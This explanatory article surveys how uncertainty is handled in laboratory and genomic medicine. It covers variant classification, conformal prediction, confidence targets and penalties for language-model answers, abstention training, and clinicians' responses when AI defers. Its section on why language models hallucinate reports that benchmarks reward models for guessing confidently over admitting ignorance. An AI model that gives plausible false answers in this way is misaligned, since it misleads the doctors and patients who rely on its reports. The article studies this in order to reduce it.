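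On 1 July 2026, ACMG (2026) announced new guidance on reporting uncertain variants. 康 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *ACMG 更新基因檢測指引 劃分不確定變異類型*, that laboratories had differed over whether to report these variants, how to describe them and whether to recommend follow-up. 康 adds that uncertain results can cause anxiety, raise costs and lead to unnecessary procedures. The guidance supports dividing uncertain variants into levels, because those at the lowest level are seldom later found to be pathogenic, while those at the highest are more likely to change class.

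There is a strong case for dividing "uncertain" into levels, because it now covers probabilities from 10% to 81% that a variant causes disease. A patient near the top of that range has good reason to ask relatives to take a test, while one near the bottom could reasonably ignore the result. But doctors may treat "uncertain, high" as a diagnosis. Most members of the 2015 working group had a similar worry when they opposed labels such as "uncertain, likely pathogenic", which an earlier guideline on larger DNA changes had used.

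Calibrated predictions can also shrink the uncertain group. Suppose a variant had 3 points from family and population evidence. Under the old limit, a prediction could add only 1 point, for a total of 4 and a 68% probability of being pathogenic. A strong prediction can now add 4 points, which raises the total to 7 and the probability to 95%, so the variant becomes likely pathogenic. *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations* (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the new cut-offs in this way to missense variants that laboratories had already reported to patients as uncertain. Any calibration error would affect exactly these patients, because the computer's score changes their result.

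### Conformal prediction as an alternative

*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) proposes using conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to limit its future error rate. Such a model could label a variant "pathogenic", "benign", both or neither. Both labels together would correspond to an uncertain result, and neither would flag a variant unlike those the model had seen.

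The proposal is general, and its demonstrations cover drug response and tumour types rather than variants. Papangelou and colleagues found only a few conformal models in genomic medicine. They also warn that the guarantees often fail when new data differ from the old, which is a serious problem because laboratories keep finding previously unseen variants.

One version sets a separate error rate for each true class, much as the FDA does for resistant and susceptible microbes. For variants, even a low rate can be too high. Pejaver and colleagues estimate that about 441 in every 10,000 rare missense variants are pathogenic. If the model may wrongly rule out "benign" for 5% of the other 9,559, it could call up to 478 benign variants pathogenic, which is more than the number that are pathogenic. For 90% of its "pathogenic" answers to be right, the error rate for benign variants would have to be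 about 0.5% or lower, even if the model found every pathogenic one.

A conformal answer is also hard to combine with other evidence. A geneticist can add a REVEL score's points to those from a family study, but "pathogenic, with a 5% error rate" has no obvious value in points. A conformal model might be more useful before the scoring, to flag variants so unfamiliar that the predictor's score should be ignored.

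## Language models told how sure they must be

Geneticists have an official category for uncertain results and a standard of 90% certainty for anything more definite. Language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more, have no such standard, and the usual tests give no credit for answering "I don't know." Under a 2025 proposal, each question would state how sure the model must be before it answers. A laboratory's written tolerance for error could sometimes be used to set that threshold.

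### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Language models often produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A laboratory equivalent might be a drug's interference with one manufacturer's assay, if only one paper describes it.

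In the second stage, developers train the model further and compare it with rival models on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random scores 25 points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero.

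Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to grade answers on a scale and could score "I don't know" below an answer with errors. The researchers doubt that adding special tests for hallucination would change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A laboratory could build something close to that for its reference ranges.

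### The penalty for a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then answering earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves the sign unchanged and gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

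Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. If a laboratory tolerates one error in 20, t is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.95/0.05, or 19 points. Answering then gains an expected 0.2 points at 96% confidence but loses an expected 1 point at 90%.

| Tolerated chance of error | Target, t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
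| 1 in 20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 99 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with the penalties expressed as marks.

Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence target, which is how sure a model must be before it answers, and they want this done in the main tests rather than in special ones. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score best when the penalty is harsh, but will lose to one that answers more often when the penalty is mild. If each question states the target, one model can do best at every target by declining whenever its confidence is too low. They call this "behavioral calibration". An examiner can check for it by asking the same questions at several targets and counting the errors, without asking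 the model for a probability.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the harm it does, but calls this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. A laboratory knows all three much better than the designer of a general test does. In a talk of the same name, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala noted that the target could change with the context.

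### Setting t for three kinds of laboratory question

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient's potassium result of 5.2 mmol/L is above the laboratory's reference range, which ends at 5.1. Ordinary software can compare two numbers without error, so a model that replaces it should have a target of at least 0.99. The greater danger is that the model uses a range recalled from its training instead of the laboratory's own. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (Meyer, Schömig and Streichert, 2025) examined how repeatable the ranges from three older OpenAI models were. A laboratory can avoid the problem by putting its own range in the prompt.

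The doctor may want to know whether the patient's potassium is above 5.1. If the method has an SD of 0.1 mmol/L and no bias, and nothing else is known about the patient, the chance is about 84%. With a target of 0.95, the model should say that the result is too close to the limit to tell. The laboratory could take this target from the share of results it allows to exceed its total allowable error (TEa). It should not take the target from the reference range, which usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people. The other 5% are healthy people with unusual results, so that figure doesn't indicate how often a model may be wrong.

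Before a laboratory can set t for advice on interference, it must decide how large an error it will accept. In the Istanbul experiment described earlier, haemoglobin at 1 g/L raised potassium by 8.0% on average, with an SD of 4.7%. If the laboratory accepts a rise of up to 12.1%, the reference change value, a sample with that much haemoglobin has about an 81% chance of being usable. A model with a target of 0.75 should call it usable, but one with a target of 0.95 should decline. If the limit is 7.3%, CLIA's limit at a potassium of 4.1 mmol/L, the chance falls to 44% and the model should not call the sample usable at either target.

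The two possible mistakes can also have different penalties. A laboratory might deduct 19 points for wrongly calling a sample usable and 3 for wrongly rejecting it. The model would then need to be 95% sure before accepting a sample but only 75% sure before rejecting one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) similarly assumes that wrongly calling a scientific claim supported is worse than wrongly calling it refuted, and that both are worse than abstaining.

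A model can easily be sure and wrong about interference because laboratories use different scales. *Real-world study*, which analysed the effect of haemolysis on 48 tests, recommends withholding the report and asking for a new sample when the haemolysis index is 2 or more. That index is a grade, and 1 means mild haemolysis. On Roche's scale, which roughly matches the haemoglobin concentration in mg/dL, a sample with an index of 2 has almost no haemolysis. The prompt should therefore include the scale used.

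Suggesting a follow-up test is harder because experts often disagree about what to order. Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders*, asked panels of three clinicians and a laboratory specialist to choose tests for 15 invented cases. Before any discussion, two experts' lists shared, on average, only 41% of the tests that appeared on either. The panels then agreed on which tests were essential, useful under some conditions or unnecessary. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, suggested 41–51% of the tests on the agreed lists, and 68–82% of its suggestions were on them.

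A high target would make the model miss even more tests. If missing a needed test does four times as much harm as ordering an unneeded one, the target should be 0.20, so the model suggests any test with more than a 20% chance of being needed. The penalty for an unneeded test is then a quarter of a point.

| Question | What counts as an error | Possible source of the tolerance | Example of t |
|---|---|---|---|
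| Is this result outside the range? | Putting it on the wrong side of the laboratory's range | Performance of the software it replaces | 0.99 |
| Is the patient's level outside the range? | Putting the true level on the wrong side | Share of results that may exceed TEa | 0.95 |
| Is this haemolysed sample usable? | Accepting a sample whose error exceeds the limit | Share of accepted samples that may exceed the limit | 0.95 |
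| Should the doctor order this test? | Suggesting a test that the patient does not need | Harm of an unneeded test compared with a missed one | 0.20 |

Only the middle two targets are based on anything like a written laboratory limit, and even for those, someone must choose how often results may exceed the limit.

### A target for each answer or a limit on the average

A confidence target applies to each answer, while a limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate across the answers a model gives. Suppose a calibrated model receives 1,000 questions and is 99% sure of its answer on 600, 96% sure on 200, 90% sure on 100 and 70% sure on the last 100.

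With a target of 0.95, the model answers the first 800 questions, with an expected 14 errors, or 1.8%. If the laboratory only requires that no more than 5% of answers be wrong, the model can answer 984 questions. Its many safer answers keep the average error rate low enough to include 84 questions on which it has a 30% chance of being wrong. Under the penalty of 19, each of those 84 answers would lose 5 points on average.

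A doctor usually sees one answer at a time and cannot tell whether it is one of the safe ones, so a target for each answer protects the doctor better. But this target is harder to check, because nobody can observe the error rate of a single answer. The laboratory has to group answers by confidence and count the errors in each group, paying most attention to the group just above the target.

### Four ways to make a model hold back

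The simplest method is to put the target and the penalty in the prompt. A laboratory can then change the target from question to question without retraining the model. But Kalai and colleagues did not test whether models follow such instructions, and they acknowledge that existing models may not.

A second method leaves the model alone and puts a threshold on a separate confidence score, as in the selective predictors described earlier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare four scores:

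- the average probability that the model gave to the words in its answer;
- the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true;
- semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times;
- a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity.

Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, but it takes more computation per question because the model has to answer each one repeatedly. A probe takes little computation to run, but someone must first mark a set of answers as right or wrong.

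The other two methods train the model itself to abstain. In fine-tuning on refusals, which includes R-Tuning, developers find questions that the model gets wrong, replace the answers with "I don't know" and train the model on the revised examples. These replacements are based on what one version of the model knew, so they can go out of date as the model changes.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A method called TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for abstaining. By Kalai's formula, these scores correspond to a confidence target of 0.50. A laboratory that wanted 0.95 would need a penalty of 19 points for each wrong answer.

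### Better answers or better abstention?

Models trained to abstain often make fewer errors than models with a threshold but no such training. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked how much of that advantage comes from abstaining on the right questions. They compared methods at the same coverage, because a model can always reduce its errors by answering fewer questions.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold and training each lead to 200 answers being withheld, 150 of which would have been wrong. The threshold doesn't change the other answers, so 150 of the remaining 800 are wrong, or 18.8%. Training also changes the answers. If it corrects 40 more of the remaining answers than it makes wrong, only 110 of the 800 are wrong, or 13.8%. The trained model has the lower selective risk, although it is no better at deciding when to abstain.

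In general, with coverage c and an original error rate r₀,

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the example, A is 5% and D is 75%.

Zhang and colleagues tested three small open models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. D averaged 84.3% with TruthRL, 59.5% with a threshold on the word probabilities, and 84.6% with a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from A, which averaged about 5%, so training the models to abstain had mainly improved their answers.

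They then trained the same models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards. These are the average error rates among answered questions, with each row at the coverage of the method it names:

| Abstention training method | Error rate with that method | Threshold on the original model (semantic entropy) | Threshold on the model trained for accuracy (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
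| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The simpler approach has only a small advantage over TruthRL. It had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, and its lead came from one of the three models. But it is more practical for a laboratory, which can move the threshold whenever its tolerance for error changes.

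The rewards in TruthRL gave much less control over when models abstained. A model that gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets r for abstaining should answer only when its confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise its threshold from 25% to 75%. For one model on one set of questions, this reduced coverage only from 79% to 77%, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. At r = 0.5, a calibrated model that followed its threshold would have been wrong on fewer than 25% of its answers, but the actual error rate was above 25% in six of the nine combinations. Training with a penalty of 19 therefore does not guarantee that a model will abstain below 95% confidence.

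These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their error rates were also much too high for a laboratory. At the coverages in the table, only one combination of model and question set had an error rate below 5% with any method. A laboratory with access to a model's internals should still try a separate threshold first, since it can set that threshold using its own labelled questions and check the result.

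### Offering "I don't know" as an option

Simply allowing a model to express uncertainty can fail. In *CLEAR*, published in May 2026, Guo, Yan and colleagues gave 17 models questions from three medical benchmarks: Indian entrance exams, US licensing exams and real cases from the journal *JAMA*. They used 1,200 questions from each benchmark, or 400 for the two OpenAI models.

One experiment removed the right answer from each question, leaving three wrong ones and an option to decline. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 declined about half the time when the option read "None of the above", but 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". A laboratory that wants its model to pass hard cases to a biochemist would be relying on an option like "I need assistance", which GPT-5.2 chose least often.

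This could realistically happen in a laboratory. A doctor might ask whether kidney failure, a drug or a hormone disorder explains a high potassium result, when the real cause is a damaged sample.

In another experiment, the answer options included "None of the above" and "I don't know", and the models were told to choose "I don't know" if they were not certain enough. On average, they did so in only 5–9% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and chose a wrong answer in 52–71%.

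Guo and colleagues' abstract reports that merely adding "I don't know" increased wrong selections. The detailed results are more mixed. Four of the 17 models behaved as one would hope and used the new option in place of some other choices. Among the others, some chose more wrong answers and some chose fewer, picking "None of the above" more often instead. GPT-5.2 went both ways:

| Change in GPT-5.2's wrong selections after adding "I don't know" | US licensing questions | *JAMA* cases |
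|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | down 2 points | up 3 points |
| Reasoning step by step first | up 7 points | down 6 points |

With 400 questions in each set, changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a developer cannot assume the option helps, though they don't show that it always does harm.

In some model families, larger models were better at finding the right answer but improved less at declining when it was missing. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models too likely to answer, though they did not test this.

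The instructions *CLEAR* describes did not include a numerical target or a penalty, so the paper does not test Kalai's proposal. A laboratory could test the proposal by giving a model the same questions with no option to decline, with the option alone, and with the option plus a stated penalty.

### Tests on laboratory questions

The early evidence on laboratory medicine is now mainly of historical interest. Jung, Kim and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Performance of Advanced Large Language Models in Laboratory Medicine*, gave 12 models 320 questions from Korean residency exams in early 2025. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered 80.0% correctly, and the average was 65.7%. In transfusion medicine the average was 38.8%, and more than half of the leading models' errors there came from gaps in knowledge of Korean rules and practice.

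Newer models do much better on this kind of exam. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, took 100 cases from a textbook and wrote five multiple-choice questions about each. The last column below applies a penalty of 19 to their results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Ordinary score | Points with a penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 480 | 20 | 96% | 100 |
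| Gemini 3 Pro | 475 | 25 | 95% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 470 | 30 | 94% | −100 |

A program that declined every question would have tied with Gemini and beaten DeepSeek. The comparison is unfair, because the prompt required an answer to every question and didn't mention a penalty. But it shows how little 95% accuracy is worth to a laboratory that considers an error 19 times as bad as a right answer is good. A model that could recognise even half of its own errors and skip those questions would score far better.

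Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, offer a way to estimate how well a model might do that. They gave two models 3,909 questions from a Chinese exam for laboratory staff, asking each question three times. (The study gives a total of 3,879, but the counts for its four exam papers add up to 3,909.) On the first attempt, DeepSeek-R1 got about 92% right and ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking about 89%.

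A laboratory might decide to release an answer only if the model gives it all three times. ChatGPT was right all three times on 3,319 questions and wrong all three times on 328. If it repeated the same wrong answer in each of the 328 cases, the rule would release 3,647 answers with an error rate of 9.0%, only slightly better than the 11.3% from asking once. For DeepSeek, the rule would reduce the error rate from 8.0% to 5.9%. The models may sometimes have given different wrong answers to the same question, in which case the rule would catch a few more errors. It would still miss most of them, because the models were usually consistent when they were wrong.

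This is a reason to be cautious about semantic entropy, which also relies on disagreement between repeated answers. It worked well on Zhang's general-knowledge questions, but a laboratory should test it on laboratory questions before using it.

Both studies may overstate the models' accuracy. The textbook and the Chinese exam questions were already public, so the models may have seen them in training, and real cases are probably harder. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), published in November, scored ten models on real-world cases in 13 laboratory categories. On 54 cases of water, electrolyte and acid–base disorders, which include potassium problems, the models averaged 0.14 and the best scored 0.21. On kidney disease, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.77. The benchmark judges each answer against several criteria, so a score of 0.14 does not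 mean that 86% of answers were wrong. But the differences between models and between subjects are a good reason to test each kind of question separately.

### Objections to confidence targets

A target works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and training can make it less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, although a probe refitted after training still worked fairly well.

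A model's confidence can also be wrong on questions unlike those in its training data. A model trained mostly on American sources may be 95% confident in a transfusion rule that doesn't apply in Korea. If only 80% of such answers are right, they lose an average of 3 points each under the penalty of 19, whereas they would break even if 95% were right. Accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. Niu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's accuracy on a Chinese medical exam rose from 75.3% to 83.5% after translation into English. A laboratory should therefore check calibration with its own questions, in its own language and for each question type.

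Free-text answers are harder to score because they may contain several claims. If a comment on a result makes five independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the comment has only a 77% chance of being error-free. To raise that to 95%, each claim would have to be about 99% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response containing a falsehood as an error, but they recognise that this treats trivial and dangerous mistakes alike.

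Abdaljalil and colleagues deal with part of this problem by splitting a scientific claim into conditions and checking each against published evidence. Their system labels a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every critical condition. Across six models, withholding the least confident answers reduced errors substantially. But the confidence score comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence, so a claim with one well-supported condition and two barely supported ones can get a high score. For advice about patients, it would be safer to base the score on the critical condition with the weakest evidence.

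The error rate for free-text answers depends heavily on what counts as an error. Ulutaş and Pekmezci also asked the three models open questions about their 100 cases and told them to admit uncertainty rather than guess. Two experts found clearly unsafe advice in 2, 4 and 5 responses respectively. ChatGPT, with 2, seems to meet a limit of one in 20, although with so few cases its true rate could be as high as 7%. But its main diagnosis fully agreed with the reference answer in only 88 cases, so its error rate would be 12% if a laboratory counted every other diagnosis as an error.

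Strict targets can also make a model decline to answer too often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. With 1,000 questions, one point for each right answer and a penalty of 19 for each wrong one, the first scores about 40 points and the second loses 800, yet the first is useless for most purposes. The second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Developers should publish coverage, the share of questions a model answers, alongside its error rate, and a laboratory should set a minimum coverage for each type of question.

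Kalai's scoring gives zero points for declining, but declining can also do harm, for example when a doctor treating an emergency at night has nobody else to ask. If declining loses h points, the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds (19 − h)/20. With h at 5, the threshold falls from 95% to 70%. The laboratory would have to decide in advance which questions get a lower threshold, because a model cannot reliably determine from a short prompt how urgent a case is.

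No professional body appears to have set a limit on errors of interpretation, and this is the hardest objection to answer. TEa and the CLIA limits apply to measurements, not to advice about them. In *Are Large Language Models ready for the lab medicine?*, a short article for the Academy of Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, Yu calls human review essential but gives no tolerable error rate. Exam pass marks are no substitute. The Chinese exam that Niu and colleagues used has a pass mark of 60%, which would imply a penalty of only 1.5 points.

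For now, a laboratory director who sets the threshold t for interpretation is making local policy and should say so. The director could first have several qualified staff answer the same questions independently. If they disagree on more than one question in 20, nobody can verify a 95% target for that kind of question, because the model's measured error rate will depend on whose answers count as right.

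## What clinicians do when the model declines

When a model declines a case, a person usually has to decide it. Most estimates of how much abstention helps come from simulations, in which researchers collect the model's answers and people's answers to the same past cases and calculate how often the two together would have been right. The researchers assume that people who receive declined cases perform as they would without the model. An experiment on clinicians suggests that this is not quite true, which matters to any laboratory whose reviewers judge the cases its software declines.

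### 259 clinicians and 45 patients

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. They used the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. It has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). A patient can have any combination of them. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to determine the correct diagnoses. An AI model scored every patient from 0 to 100 for each cause, for a total of 135 predictions.

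Each clinician judged nine patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians were randomly assigned to see all of the model's predictions, and 134 to see the same display with some predictions withheld. Where a prediction was withheld, the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians in this group could not continue until they had confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

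The researchers, rather than an algorithm, used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They picked 28 predictions, about 90% of them wrong, for 23 of the patients. The other 107, about 91% of them right, stayed visible to both groups. The model therefore had a coverage of 79% and a selective risk of about 9%.

These are the results for the 28 predictions, with 95% confidence intervals. The diagnosis figures come from the paper's first version (August 2025), and the treatment figures come from a later revision.

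| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses right | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Treatment decisions right | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Clinicians were less accurate when they saw the model's predictions, most of which were wrong. Withholding those predictions restored most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis but less than half in treatment.

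The first version reported that when the model deferred, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments, in relative terms, than with no AI. Missed diagnoses rose 7 percentage points, from 39% to 46%, and missed treatments rose 11 points, from 31% to 42% of the treatments patients needed. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

Clinicians missed needed treatments about as often after a deferral as after seeing the mostly wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments.

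Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though their understanding had been checked. Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions with visible scores. For example, if a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the model gives a high score for pneumonia but defers on heart failure, a clinician might prescribe antibiotics without treating the heart failure.

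### How far to trust the result

The confidence intervals overlap heavily, even where the difference is significant. Much of their width reflects uncertainty about how hard these few cases are, which affects all three columns alike. The rows also come from separate statistical models, so they aren't exactly consistent. For example, with predictions withheld, clinicians got 45% of treatment decisions wrong, although the rate for each kind of error was below 45%.

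Random assignment makes the two groups who saw the AI display comparable. The comparison with no AI is weaker because every clinician did those cases first, and practice or tiredness could have changed their later answers. The survey took about 20 minutes, so tiredness was probably a small factor. The clearest finding was on missed treatments, but the researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as the main outcome, so the finding needs repeating.

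No group had predictions withheld without being told, so the study cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of seeing scores for only some conditions. It also provides little evidence of how a real threshold would perform, since a confidence score would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that the usual aggregate measures can hide failures of selective prediction in clinical classification. Clinicians may also take more care with a real patient than with a survey that offers a $50 gift card.

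Experience with decision support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one at work, missed treatments rose by 2 points after a deferral, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Longer medical training made no difference to missed treatments, which rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

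The type of task seems to matter too. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A blood panel is more like the respiratory cases, because software can release most of its results and hold one.

Abstention can also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random, and the advice was equally good in both conditions. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice from the adviser that abstained, while the others tended to accept less. If laboratory staff respond in the same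 way, which nobody has tested, the same threshold could make a senior biochemist trust the software more and a trainee trust it less.

### Learning to defer

An ordinary abstention threshold depends only on the model's confidence. In learning to defer, the developer also uses data on how often the human is right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers.

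If every error costs the same and review costs nothing, the best rule, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set it out, is to defer when

P(human is right | this case) ≥ P(model is right | this case)

If a model is 80% sure of an answer and the reviewer gets 70% of such cases right, a fixed threshold of 90% would send the case to the reviewer and lower the chance of a right answer. If the model is 95% sure on another case, but a technologist who can see a clot in the tube is right 99% of the time, the fixed threshold would leave the case with the model, while the learned rule would defer it to the technologist.

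Review does cost something, and Chow's rule can include both the cost and the reviewer's mistakes. Let p be the model's chance of being right, h the reviewer's, C the cost of an error and a the cost of a review. The model should defer when

(1 − p) × C > a + (1 − h) × C

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error and the reviewer is never wrong, the threshold is 90%, as in the first section. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 85%.

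### CoDoC, step by step

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built at Google and DeepMind and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works with a finished diagnostic model that nobody may alter, which suits a hospital that has bought an approved product:

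1. The hospital collects past cases that the diagnostic model did not train on. For each, it records the model's confidence score, the true answer (from a biopsy, for example) and the clinician's opinion.
2. From these, CoDoC estimates how often each score occurs for each combination of true answer and clinician's opinion. It smooths the estimates, because a small set of cases may include very few with disease.
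3. The hospital chooses how much weight to give to finding disease and how much to avoiding false alarms.
4. At each score, CoDoC calculates whether the clinician or the model does better by that weighting.
5. The scores at which the clinician does better form the deferral region. A separate set of cases determines how much smoothing to use.
6. When a new case has a score in that region, it goes to the usual clinical workflow without AI. Otherwise the model's answer stands.

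Dvijotham and colleagues tested this on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people read each mammogram and a third reader may settle disagreements. The cancers counted include those doctors found up to 39 months later, which partly explains the low detection rates.

| | Women with cancer identified | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
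| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancer | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With deferral to the two-reader workflow, CoDoC reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. At one setting, it beat the readers on both cancer detection and false alarms. At another, which found more cancer, false alarms rose from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women. This met the study's definition of "non-inferior", which allowed a rise of up to 5 percentage points, enough to more than double the false alarms. A screening programme might choose a much smaller margin.

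Deferral does not always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. It barely improved the two strongest, even when the researchers chose its deferral regions using the test data. Those systems were already much better than the radiologists, and their scores gave little indication of which cases a radiologist would get right.

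The clinicians' opinions in all these tests came from past readings, so Dvijotham and colleagues relied on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues later tested. In practice, a radiologist would know that the model had declined every mammogram in the queue.

### Reviewers change during the day

Most methods for learning to defer also assume that the human is equally accurate all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17% of healthy cases to 28%. A deferral threshold based on the early-morning readings would therefore be wrong for the late-morning ones.

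Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert's accuracy drops. It did better than standard methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. It also learns only from the cases it deferred, and it needs someone to check the expert's answers soon afterwards. Laboratories seldom find out that quickly whether a technologist was right to release a result.

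Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, linked expert accuracy to workload instead of time. In one of their simulated curves, the expert starts at 90% accuracy, improves to 100% after warming up, and then declines towards 70% as cases accumulate. Each deferral therefore makes later ones slightly less reliable, so the system must weigh the current case against those still to come. The method outperformed earlier ones, again with simulated experts, but it did not account for any recovery during a session.

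The right threshold may also depend on who is on duty. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening, first checks which experts are available and then chooses among them. A laboratory with several biochemists by day and one technologist at night may need a different threshold for each shift.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, found that using AI to sort mammograms consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection, but that using it in place of the second reader could simply move work to arbitration. The review calls for studies to report the net number of human readings alongside accuracy, a figure that would be just as useful for autoverification.

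### What this means for laboratory staff

No study appears to have compared how laboratory staff judge results a model has declined with how they judge the same results in an ordinary queue, but there is some direct evidence on how well staff find errors.

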